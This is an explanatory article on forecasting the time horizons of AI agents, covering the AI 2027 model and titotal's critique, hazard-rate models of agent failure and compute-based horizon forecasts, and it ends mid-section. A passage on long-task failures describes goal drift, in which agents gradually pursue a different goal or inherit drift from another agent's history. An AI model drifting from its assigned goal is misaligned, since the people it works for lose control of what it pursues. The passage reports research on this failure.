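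The date now depends on *r* instead. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 delays a one-month horizon by only about four months, but it delays a ten-year horizon by ten months and moves the infinite horizon from month 40 to month 80. At 0.95 the choice of threshold also matters more again, because a 1,000-year horizon arrives 27 months after a one-month horizon. At *r* = 0.99 growth is still superexponential, but the horizon becomes infinite only after 33 years. It takes 76 months to reach 1,000 years, nearly as long as if the doubling time were constant. When Filan suggested to Lifland on AXRP that multiplying the threshold by a thousand adds only a few seconds near the asymptote, Lifland answered that it "depends how strong the superexponential is".

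Nobody has measured *r*, and it is hard to estimate from early data. In the example, the horizon reaches one working week after 17 months with *r* = 0.9, 19 months with *r* = 0.95 and 21 months with constant doublings. An error of half a doubling in one model's horizon is enough to make one curve look like its neighbour. By month 40, however, the horizon is infinite with *r* = 0.9, nearly six working years with *r* = 0.95 and about six months with constant doublings.

 

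The last row of the table uses the part of the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … that begins at 1/10. Its second doubling is 9% shorter than its first, so it starts out almost exactly like *r* = 0.9 and reaches a one-month horizon only a month later than that row does. The horizon never becomes infinite, but by month 40 it has reached about 41 working years, which already counts as effectively unbounded. Whether a curve diverges therefore matters less than how quickly its doublings shrink over the range of task lengths that people set.

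### What the starting horizon changes

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, examined the supplement and its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The supplement describes the shrinking doublings in words, so titotal derived the formula and found that the date when the horizon becomes infinite depends only on *D* and *r*. With AI 2027's central estimate of 4.5 months for *D*, that date falls 45 months after the start, around the end of 2028. On this curve, even an agent that started with a one-nanosecond horizon would reach a trillion-year horizon before the end of 2029.

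A Reddit user had tried something similar with the full simulation, starting from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date stayed in mid-2026, and the median moved only to 2035. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the newsletter author Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed that this exposed a fault and suggested that the acceleration should not begin until horizons are at least minutes long. He was less troubled that the formula produces nonsense after the date when horizons become infinite, because he thought this an acceptable way for a model of a singularity to fail.

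Lifland and his colleagues replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because they think the time a doubling takes depends on how capable the agents already are. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes. If a doubling takes 4.5 months at 15 minutes and each earlier one took longer by the same rule, the doubling at 15 nanoseconds takes 16 years, and the infinite horizon is more than 160 years away.

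This answers the nanosecond example and makes it possible to check the rule against past progress. The rule implies that horizons took 69 months to grow from two seconds, the figure METR's data give for GPT-3, to 15 minutes. The actual gap between GPT-3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 57 months. That is a fair match for such a crude rule, but Lifland and his colleagues doubt that a two-second horizon means much for a model as weak as GPT-3, and other curves also match the past.

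### The grounds for the curve

titotal found the arguments for this particular curve weak, and one of them backwards. The supplement had suggested in a footnote that companies now release models sooner after finishing them, and that allowing for this would make growth look more superexponential. Suppose a company finishes one model seven months before releasing it and the next only one month before, and the releases are a year apart. The company actually took 18 months to get from one to the other. Correcting for the delay makes recent progress slower, and the authors withdrew the argument.

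The recent speed-up fits a single switch to a faster exponential, which Rein guessed at, as well as it fits shrinking doublings. Lifland and his colleagues accept that the speed-up is not strong evidence for shrinking doublings and say they rely on the conceptual arguments.

The most important of these is the claim that longer tasks require fewer new skills. AI 2027 suggests that going from one week to one year might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. Each of those steps is between five and six doublings, and 0.9 raised to that power is a little over a half, so the claim is consistent with the 10% figure. But both are intuitions. titotal doubts the claim for people, since an amateur with tutorials can do a week's programming job while a year's job needs someone with years of experience. It seems even more doubtful for language models, which learn from examples and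 have far more examples of short tasks. thezvi defends the claim, arguing that a person who can reliably sustain an effort for a year has solved most of the difficulties of sustaining it for ten, and that the remaining obstacles, such as ageing and changing priorities, don't apply to AIs.

The forecast is hardest to defend at the far end of the curve. On AI 2027's central estimates, the horizon grows from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks, before counting any help from AI. A company can't add much computing power, data or staff in that time, so this growth would be possible only if agents needed almost nothing more to do the longer tasks. The argument from skills predicts this, but no measurement has shown it.

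In a footnote to the supplement, Lifland and Jurkovic conceded that even a superhuman AI might have a finite time horizon, because METR's measure depends on absolute success. They thought that extremely long horizons would still lend some support to superexponential growth, but weren't sure how relevant this was to the range they were forecasting. One can read their formula as an approximation that only has to hold up to the threshold. Lifland later became more confident, and he and his colleagues now think 45% was too low. He argued on AXRP that an AI better than the best human at nearly every task would succeed almost every time at every length, and that agents would approach this gradually. If so, the curve of success against task length should flatten as agents improve, though he added that this didn't seem to be happening yet.

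### The text, the code and a graph

Some of the problems titotal found are differences between what the supplement describes and what the code does. The option called "exponential" is exponential only before the model accounts for AI speeding up research. That speedup applies to all three shapes, so even constant doublings shrink in calendar time. The authors added a note clarifying this.

The model's feedback from AI progress to research speed also contained a mistake. The model multiplies the speed of algorithmic research by about 1.1 at the start and, on Lifland's central estimate, by 8.5 once a superhuman coder exists. titotal ran the calculation backwards to 2022 and got a multiplier of about 0.6, which would mean AI tools had been slowing researchers down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that the tools of 2022–2024 had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. The authors traced the problem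 to their code. Lifland had intended to interpolate only the gain above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87, at the halfway point, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier and gave √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. Correcting this moved the median by about nine months.

With the mistake in place, the shrinking doublings also fitted METR's earlier measurements badly. Once the authors removed it, the shrinking doublings fitted well and the constant doublings fitted worse. The authors call this partly luck, since they hadn't tested the model against past data before publishing it.

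AI 2027's website and its authors' social media posts also featured a graph of time horizons rising along a superexponential curve. The caption gave each doubling as taking 15% less time than the last, whereas the model uses 10%, and the model did not generate the curve. Lifland told titotal that he had meant it only to give a rough sense of the forecast. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, another author, had presented new measurements on this graph as weak support for AI 2027. The authors apologised for the graph but pointed out that its curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so a correct graph would have made the new measurements look more favourable to their forecast.

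The supplement's other model, which Lifland trusted more, starts from the date when AI reaches the level of the best humans on RE-Bench and then adds separate estimates for the remaining gaps. The text describes a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but the code never uses it. The forecasters entered their own dates instead, using the curve only as a guide. titotal at first wrote that the supplement left these dates out, then found them in a table and corrected the claim. The authors have since dropped RE-Bench from their modelling.

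### Other curves through the same points

titotal also fitted AI 2027's formula to METR's measurements directly, without any feedback from AI. The best fit has a first doubling of 4.6 months and a reduction of 8.4% per doubling, which is close to the 10% that Lifland had guessed. But a second curve, in which the exponent is a quadratic function of time, fits equally well with the same number of parameters. The first gives an infinite horizon by 2030. The quadratic one gives a horizon of a few months at that date, and it never becomes infinite.

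To show how little the data rule out, titotal drew six curves and estimated when each would reach the two forecasters' thresholds. titotal endorses none of the curves.

| Assumption | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter, starting from the pace of 2024–2025 | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's shrinking doublings with help from AI, using Jurkovic's estimates | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
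| Constant doublings at the pace of 2024–2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Quadratic exponent | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Constant doublings at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at ten hours | never | never |

Some of these curves fit only if one ignores the earliest models, and each needs a justification. Lifland and his colleagues, who wrote AI 2027, agree with this part of titotal's critique but disagree about what follows from it. titotal concludes that people shouldn't base life decisions on such a model and should prefer plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland and his colleagues reply that people can't avoid such decisions, since someone choosing whether to go to law school is already betting on when AI will transform the job market. They think a flawed model together with intuition is a better guide than intuition alone.

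Both positions are reasonable, but they support different uses of the forecast. The six curves show that a superhuman coder in 2027 was compatible with the early 2025 data, but they give no reason to think it likely. The 40–45% probability of shrinking doublings came from the forecasters' judgement. When Filan interviewed Lifland in 2026, METR's latest 50% horizon was about 14 hours, far below the 1.5 months that the two fastest curves gave for mid-2026.

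### The corrected date

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, mostly in response to another critic, Peter Johnson. According to Lifland and Jurkovic, the changes moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to February 2029, using Lifland's estimates. The largest change added 13 months by allowing for diminishing returns, since each improvement in algorithms takes more research than the last. Correcting the mistake in the feedback added another nine months, bringing the median to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

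The May version also let the shrink factor vary around its old value. This moved the median by only a month, because some runs became faster and others slower. The factor still matters, since a different central value would shift the median.

Another change, which moved the forecast by five months, let the acceleration start late. Doublings now shrink from the outset in only a quarter of the runs, and in most of the others they begin to shrink at some longer horizon. titotal objected that if growth is still exponential today, the recent speed-up can't be evidence for later acceleration. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the case for easier doublings is much stronger at long horizons. They think going from 100 to 1,000 years is likely easier than going from one day to ten, but are less sure about going from one week to ten. A late start fits the argument from skills better than a constant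 10% reduction does, but it also means that the measurements available in 2025 could hardly test the acceleration.

Filan asked Lifland on AXRP whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past equally well, put the infinite horizon in 2045 instead of 2027, and have just as good a forecast. Lifland said this problem is unavoidable until forecasters find a trend that more of them agree on how to extend. He said the two biggest limitations of forecasting from time horizons were the shape of the superexponential and the wide disagreement about how capable an AI must be to automate coding. That disagreement matters less only if the doublings shrink quickly.

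## How errors add up over a long task, May 2025 to early 2026

In AI 2027's model, each doubling of the horizon can be easier than the last. A month after that forecast appeared, Toby Ord, an AI governance researcher at Oxford University, proposed an explanation of agents' failures that gives no reason to expect this. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggests that an agent is about equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Longer tasks have more of these minutes, so length alone makes failure more likely.

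### The half-life model

The idea comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If it has the same value λ in every minute, the probability of getting through a task of *t* minutes is

*S*(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀), where *T*₅₀ = ln 2 / λ

Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, so the 50% horizon *T*₅₀ is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at a quarter of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. This is why an agent with an even chance of finishing one day's work has only a 25% chance of finishing two days' work in a row.

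The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is predicted to be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. With a doubling time of seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon about four years after.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first paper, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32, given how noisy the estimates are. Later models are further from 0.32. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours in March 2026. A ratio of 0.32 would put its 80% horizon at nearly four hours, but METR's fit gave little more than one.

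Part of that gap comes from how the curve is fitted. In a March analysis of its own assumptions, METR (2026) explains that the curve shifts substantially when an AI model fails a few very easy tasks. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell to nine hours and its 80% horizon rose to more than two hours, returning the ratio to about a quarter. Errors in the estimated lengths of tasks also push the two horizons apart. The ratio is therefore a weak test of the model, though it has stayed below the predicted value.

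Ord's explanation for a constant hazard rate assumes that a task consists of many subtasks, all of which have to succeed, and that agents rarely recover from a failed one. He found that his curve, which has one adjustable number, fitted METR's data about as well as METR's curve, which has two, but he had not formally compared them. He also left open whether the pattern would hold for other tasks. It may not hold for SWE-Lancer, a set of paid software jobs. METR reports that OpenAI found no correlation there between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should roughly track the hours of work involved.

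Human performance didn't fit the constant hazard rate model either. METR's human testers succeeded at about half of tasks an hour and a half long, and at more than 20% of tasks around 12 hours long. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard rate would predict 0.4%. Ord's text gives 6.25%, which understates the gap, because it halves the success rate with each doubling of length instead of every 90 minutes. People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. The testers also differed in ability, and even if each had a constant hazard rate, their combined success rate would fall more slowly than a single half-life would predict.

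### From errors per step to a horizon

The same model works with steps instead of minutes. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each fails with probability *e* independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task. The agent then succeeds with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to one half gives the horizon in steps:

*n* = ln 2 / −ln(1 − *e*) ≈ ln 2 / *e*

The approximation holds when *e* is small. With a 1% error rate the horizon is 69 steps, and with 0.5% it is 138. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, and the horizon is infinite only if the error rate is zero.

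*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for any success rate and uses it to explain why progress can look slow on short tests. Improving accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% is a gain of half a percentage point, and improving it from 99.5% to 99.75% is a gain of only a quarter of a point, but each doubles the horizon. Horizons can therefore grow exponentially while scores on short questions barely improve.

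They describe the horizon as growing hyperbolically with accuracy, because it rises without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. This is different from growing hyperbolically over time. For the horizon to become infinite on a definite date, accuracy has to reach exactly 100% on that date.

How the horizon changes over time depends on how the error rate falls. The table shows the horizon, calculated from the step formula, for five possible paths of the error rate. All five start at a 1% error rate, which gives a horizon of 69 steps.

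| Path of the error rate | Horizon after 35 months | Horizon after 70 months | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 7 months | 2,200 steps | 71,000 steps | exponential, always finite |
| First halving takes 7 months, each later one 10% less time | 6,600 | infinite | finite-time divergence |
| Falls in a straight line to zero in month 70 | 140 | infinite | finite-time divergence |
| Falls to a half, a third, a quarter … after 7, 14, 21 … months | 420 | 760 | subexponential |
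| The part above 0.01% halves every 7 months | 1,700 | 6,300 | levels off at 6,900 steps |

The second row shows AI 2027's rule as an error rate. The straight line's error rate also reaches zero at a definite date, but one month before then its horizon is still only about 4,900 steps, far shorter than the exponential's. A horizon that looks slow-growing can therefore still become infinite in finite time, even though a faster-growing one may never do so.

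The best-known scaling law in machine learning suggests the exponential path. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) starts from this law, under which a model's error in predicting text falls as a power of the compute used to train it. Halving the error therefore always requires multiplying compute by the same factor, about 90 on one standard estimate. If compute grows exponentially, the error halves at regular intervals and never reaches zero.

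But that estimate can't explain most of the growth in horizons. The 10,000-fold growth in training computation since GPT-2 is enough for only about two halvings, while the horizon doubled about ten times. Agents must have improved in ways that text-prediction accuracy doesn't capture, and the ability to recover from mistakes is an obvious candidate.

### How an imperfect agent could have an infinite horizon

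In the step formula, any single error makes the whole task fail. People often make mistakes and still finish long projects, because they notice and fix most of them. An agent could do the same, so its horizon might become infinite without its steps becoming perfect. The conditions below follow from the definitions and are not findings about real agents.

An agent that repairs a fixed share of its errors still has a finite horizon, because every further step adds the same small risk of a fatal error. If it makes an error on 1% of its steps and repairs nine out of ten, a fatal error occurs on 0.1% of steps, and the horizon is 693 steps instead of 69. Repairing 99 out of 100 raises it to about 6,900.

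What matters is the total hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over the whole task. Call it Λ(*t*). The probability of success is then

*S*(*t*) = e^(−Λ(*t*))

If Λ never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, the agent succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length. An infinite 80% horizon requires Λ to never exceed about 0.22.

Suppose the hazard is 0.01 on the first step and falls by 2% with each later step, perhaps because the agent learns how the project works. Over an endless task, the hazards add up to 0.01/0.02, or 0.5. The agent succeeds at 61% of endless tasks, so its 50% horizon is infinite, although its 80% horizon is only 29 steps. If the hazard falls by only 1% per step, the total is 1 and the 50% horizon is finite, at about 117 steps.

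A falling hazard rate does not suffice by itself. The Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts that wear out or get more dependable with age, is

*S*(*t*) = e^(−(*t*/*s*)^κ)

where *s* sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. When κ is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is Ord's. When κ is below 1, the hazard rate falls towards zero as the task goes on. But the total hazard is (*t*/*s*)^κ, which grows without limit for any κ above zero. The 50% horizon is *s* · (ln 2)^(1/κ), which is always finite. Lowering κ while *s* stays the same even shortens it, since ln 2 is less than one.

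METR's fitted curve behaves similarly. For long tasks, its hazard rate falls roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, so the total hazard still grows without limit, though very slowly. The total is limited only if the slope falls to zero while the intercept stays positive, in which case all of the hazard comes at the very start of the task.

On this route to an infinite horizon, the slope approaches zero and the 80% horizon should become an ever smaller fraction of the 50% horizon. In METR's curve the 80% horizon is 4^(−1/β) times the 50% horizon, where β is the slope measured against the natural logarithm of length. A slope of 1 gives a ratio of a quarter, and a slope of 0.6 gives a tenth. The ratio is lower for Opus 4.6 than for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the Opus 4.6 figure depends heavily on failures at very easy tasks. METR also tested several curves on tasks left out of the fit, and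 a single slope shared by all models predicted best. This result does not support the idea that slopes are approaching zero, though the data may just be too noisy to estimate a slope for each model.

A more promising approach is for the agent to check its work more carefully on longer tasks. Suppose each round of checking catches nine errors in ten, independently of earlier rounds. Each extra round then multiplies the horizon by ten, so a task ten times as long needs only one more round. Such an agent could handle a task of any length, with the amount of checking per step growing only with the logarithm of the length.

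The assumption of independence is the weak point, because an agent that overlooked a mistake once may overlook it again for the same reason. If one error in a thousand is of a kind the agent never recognises, no amount of checking will extend the horizon beyond about 69,000 steps. A program that runs the code and tests the result doesn't miss errors in the same way the agent does, which is a good reason to expect the longest horizons on verifiable tasks.

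### An experiment that counts the steps

METR scores only the result of a task, so its scores can't show where in the task an agent went wrong. Sinha and colleagues designed an artificial task in which they could check every step. They gave a model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The prompt contained both the plan and the dictionary, so any failure was due to execution rather than a lack of planning or knowledge.

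They first tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, giving them one word per turn and no room to reason before answering. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that fall would have taken 69 turns, so the models were getting worse as the task went on. Larger models lasted much longer than small ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

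To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. When the whole history was correct, the largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the researchers inserted, the worse the models did on later turns, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. Larger models were just as susceptible, and asking a model to verify its answers didn't fully eliminate the effect.

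Under self-conditioning the hazard rate rises during a task, which is worse than Ord's model assumes. But the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may have weakened the tendency to continue the text as it stands. These models also start each turn without their earlier reasoning, which may help, as removing the history helped the other models.

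The researchers then measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even the largest models they tried failed beyond six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the chance of error is the same at every step, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,900.

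These results are evidence against the view that long tasks pose a special obstacle for agents. One failure grew with task length and persisted in larger models, but it went away when developers changed how they trained the models. The results don't show that a horizon can become infinite, since a model that makes one error in 10,000 steps still has a finite horizon. The experiment also gives no credit for self-correction and includes none of the choices an agent faces in real work. Sinha and colleagues regard success at it as necessary but not sufficient for long tasks.

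### Whether the hazard rate falls during a task

In January, Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data to find out whether agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. He wanted to know whether larger models had developed better ways of correcting errors, as large animals probably have. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, but doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often.

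He found κ below 1 for every model, which suggests that an agent's hazard rate falls during a task. The leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and people had about 0.37. Newer and more capable models had a much lower hazard rate, but their κ was no closer to the human value. When Hamilton added new data in February, GPT-5 and Claude Opus matched people on the time scale but still differed in κ. On this reading, developers have made errors rarer without making the hazard rate fall more steeply during a task.

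The following table shows what the shape means for agents with the same 50% horizon.

| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | κ = 1 (constant hazard) | κ = 0.6 (many agents) | κ = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| A hundred times | practically 0 | 0.002% | 2% |

A lower κ therefore helps on long tasks and hurts on short ones. It also explains the gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons better than a constant hazard rate does. With κ between 0.6 and 0.9, the 80% horizon is 0.15 to 0.28 times the 50% horizon, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio falls in that range.

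After reading this, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026) that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate after all. He was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with a second adjustable parameter always fits at least as well. He was still puzzled by the result for Claude Opus 4.5. It had a long 50% horizon but an unremarkable 80% horizon, so he had been quite sure that its κ would be close to the human value, but it was close to that of the other agents.

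Neither Hamilton nor Ord considers the matter settled. The Weibull curve fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve does. Hamilton found that each curve fit better for seven models, with METR's slightly ahead overall. The curves differ most at the extremes, where the data are thinnest. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on METR's. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with flaws in far fewer than 1% of them, but its whole collection had only about 230 tasks.

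A more basic problem, which Ord had mentioned in a footnote to his first paper, is that mixing easier and harder tasks can make the hazard rate appear to fall even when it is constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest. It fails at 28% of one-hour tasks, but increasing the length from five hours to six eliminates only 8.5% of its remaining successes, because most successes at greater lengths come from the easier kind of task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, later proved that a curve of success against task length can't reveal how the hazard rate changes within a task.

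The shape matters less for the growth of horizons than it seems to. If κ stays the same from one generation of agents to the next, the 50% horizon is proportional to the time scale *s*. Whether the horizon grows exponentially or diverges then depends on how *s* grows, just as it depended on how the error rate fell in the step model. Hamilton's finding implies better odds for a given agent on very long tasks, but it gives no reason to think that later doublings of the horizon come more easily.

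### Failures that appear only in long tasks

All of these curves treat long tasks as differing from short ones only in length. Some researchers think long tasks also cause kinds of failure that short tasks don't, which a test with short tasks would miss. Those who accept the argument from skills reply that each such failure reflects a missing general ability, and that extra length will no longer matter once agents acquire it.

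Losing track of the work is the best documented of these failures. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, describes studies of web tasks in which success rates fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task came after a long history of other interactions. The necessary information was still in the text the model could see, but the agents had mostly forgotten the objective and were repeating the same steps. In long conversations, software agents similarly reread files they had already processed and repeated commands that had failed. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) traces some failures to assumptions an agent never checks, such as which folder it is working in. Each action makes sense in itself, but later ones build on the mistake.

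Longer tasks can lower accuracy even when an agent does every step in order. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, chains of simple calculations with either 24 or 48 steps, the first 24 of which were the same in both. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task and in 573 of 800 when 24 more followed. Further experiments suggested the main cause for this model was the longer list of numbers in the prompt.

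Better record-keeping is the natural remedy, and it looks like a general skill. An agent that knows what to write down on a two-day task probably knows it on a two-month task. With a method called Context-Folding, an agent can open a separate workspace for part of a task and bring back only a short summary. But a summary always leaves something out, and the agent has to guess what will matter later. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes this trade-off as unsolved because compressing an agent's history can silently erase parts of it. An agent compresses its history more often on a longer project, so its guesses have to get better as projects get longer, and even a general skill may never be good enough for every length.

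An agent can also gradually start pursuing a different goal, even if it remembers everything. Researchers call this goal drift, and *The Horizon Gap* cites work that found it distinct from a loss of accuracy. In experiments in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), many agents drifted under pressure from material in their context, though most of the models did extremely well on tests with a single exchange. An agent can also pick up the drift from another agent's history, which complicates any plan to split a year's work among many agents that hand it on to one another.

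The same experiments also support the reply. Small changes to an agent's standing instructions could consistently change its behaviour, and the researchers warn that leaving a constraint unstated may make an agent vulnerable to drift. Rereading the goal and comparing it with the work so far takes the same ability in the fiftieth week as in the first. Goal drift also resembles self-conditioning, since in both cases a model follows its own history instead of the task. Training has already removed self-conditioning in at least one setting, but nobody has yet shown that it removes drift over weeks of work.

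Late feedback is a bigger problem for training than for an agent at work, because developers can't collect many scores when each one takes months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. It describes two tests from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, November 2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

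These tests show a weakness in judgement, but they are little evidence of how task length affects agents. A person can score an argument in minutes, and an agent with poor judgement will fail even at a task that short. Judgement learned on quick tasks might carry over to slow ones, as it partly does in people. If it doesn't, an agent's time horizon will depend on how soon the results of its work become clear. The horizon may then be effectively unbounded for software that a program can test, but short for choosing research directions.

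There is the least evidence about dependence on other people, because METR's tasks don't involve them. In the closest measurement, METR found that agents did substantially worse when reviewers assessed their work as a whole than when a program scored it, so a colleague may still send back work that passes the tests.

Someone who expects an effectively unbounded horizon can answer that short tasks also require talking to colleagues, or that agents will replace the colleagues. But copies of one model may not make a good team. *The Horizon Gap* describes a mathematical analysis in which agents with different roles end up taking nearly identical actions, because each relies more on the same general training than on the few lines that define its role. The remedy, according to the analysis, is to keep giving each agent evidence specific to its part of the work. On a long project, much of that evidence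 comes from customers, managers and other people outside the team, who answer at their own pace no matter how capable the agents are.

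## Models that tie the horizon to computing power, November 2025 to August 2026

METR plots time horizons against dates, but agents improve because companies train them with more computing power and find better algorithms, mostly through experiments that also need computing power. That computing power has grown at a fairly steady rate since 2019. If this growth produces the steady trend in horizons, as Rein suggested to Filan, the trend will change when the growth rate does.

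Suppose a company's computing power doubles every seven months and the horizon doubles with it. The horizon then follows METR's original trend. If a chip shortage means computing power takes 14 months to double, the horizon will also take 14 months. A forecaster looking only at dates might conclude that agents had reached tasks too long for them, although nothing about long tasks had changed.

Forecasters expect growth in computing power to slow. Lifland said on AXRP that companies can't keep increasing investment, chip supply and staff at present rates for more than a few years unless AI has automated a lot of work by then. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and that its growth then slows gradually, from a doubling in 2030 to 25% a year in 2058.

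### A horizon that grows only as fast as computing power

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn this idea into a model with two equations. In the first, the horizon *Y* depends only on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by a factor *A* for better algorithms:

*Y* = *F*(*A* · *C*)

They leave the function *F* open at this stage. The second equation, which they take from the economics of innovation, gives the speed at which algorithms improve:

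d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ

Here *E* is the computing power spent on experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. More experiments raise this rate and past progress lowers it. It settles where the two effects balance, which is where

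growth rate of *A* = (λ/β) × growth rate of *E*

Computing power is growing so fast that this takes only months. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of total computing power, so that both grow at the same rate *g*. Effective compute therefore grows at (1 + λ/β)*g*. If a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%, the result is

growth rate of *Y* = γ(1 + λ/β)*g*

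Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon grew at a constant rate, and OpenAI's computing power for research and training grew at a roughly constant rate. So γ must have been constant too, which makes *F* a power law. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of computing power, so if computing power's growth rate halves, the horizon's does too.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With those values, doubling all of a company's computing power lengthens the horizon by about 85%. The 10,000-fold increase since GPT-2 would then double the horizon about 12 times, which roughly fits the ten or so doublings that occurred.

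Because a power law gives a finite horizon for any finite amount of effective compute, the horizon in this model never becomes infinite. It also stops growing exponentially as soon as computing power does.

### The missing researchers

The second equation has no term for researchers. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments are the bottleneck, so adding a million AI researchers without adding computers would not speed up progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, a takeoff in which AIs improve their own algorithms ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. If computing power stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but each doubling of *A* would take longer than the last. Whitfill and colleagues call the bottleneck assumption contestable and say their forecast holds only until such a takeoff begins.

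They also tried adding human researchers to the model. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of computing power reduces the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But the number of human researchers doesn't depend on how good the AIs are. A feedback loop could arise only if AIs did the research themselves, which this version also leaves out.

### Testing the power law

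If the model is right, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute among language models trained with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models whose members differ mainly in size. They inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks and measured Llama's on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

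A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark. Llama's small and large models all trained on the same text, which leaves the largest ones short of data for their size. When Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this, the figure rose to 95%, though the points still levelled off a little at the top. The researchers consider the result consistent with their theory but not decisive.

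The test provides little evidence about the long horizons in dispute. Both families date from 2024, when no model had yet reached a one-hour horizon, whereas the argument from skills is that doublings become easier at horizons of weeks or years. The slight bend counts against that argument, since it means that later doublings take more computing power.

The derivation also starts from a constant seven-month doubling time, but horizons have doubled about every four months since 2024. For the model to fit this faster pace, either computing power must also have grown much faster or γ must have risen. Easier doublings would appear in this model as a rising γ.

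### Why 80% reliability comes seven years late

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030, which the news site The Information had reported, for their forecast. On those figures, computing power grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. They assume that the 2029–2030 growth rate continues afterwards.

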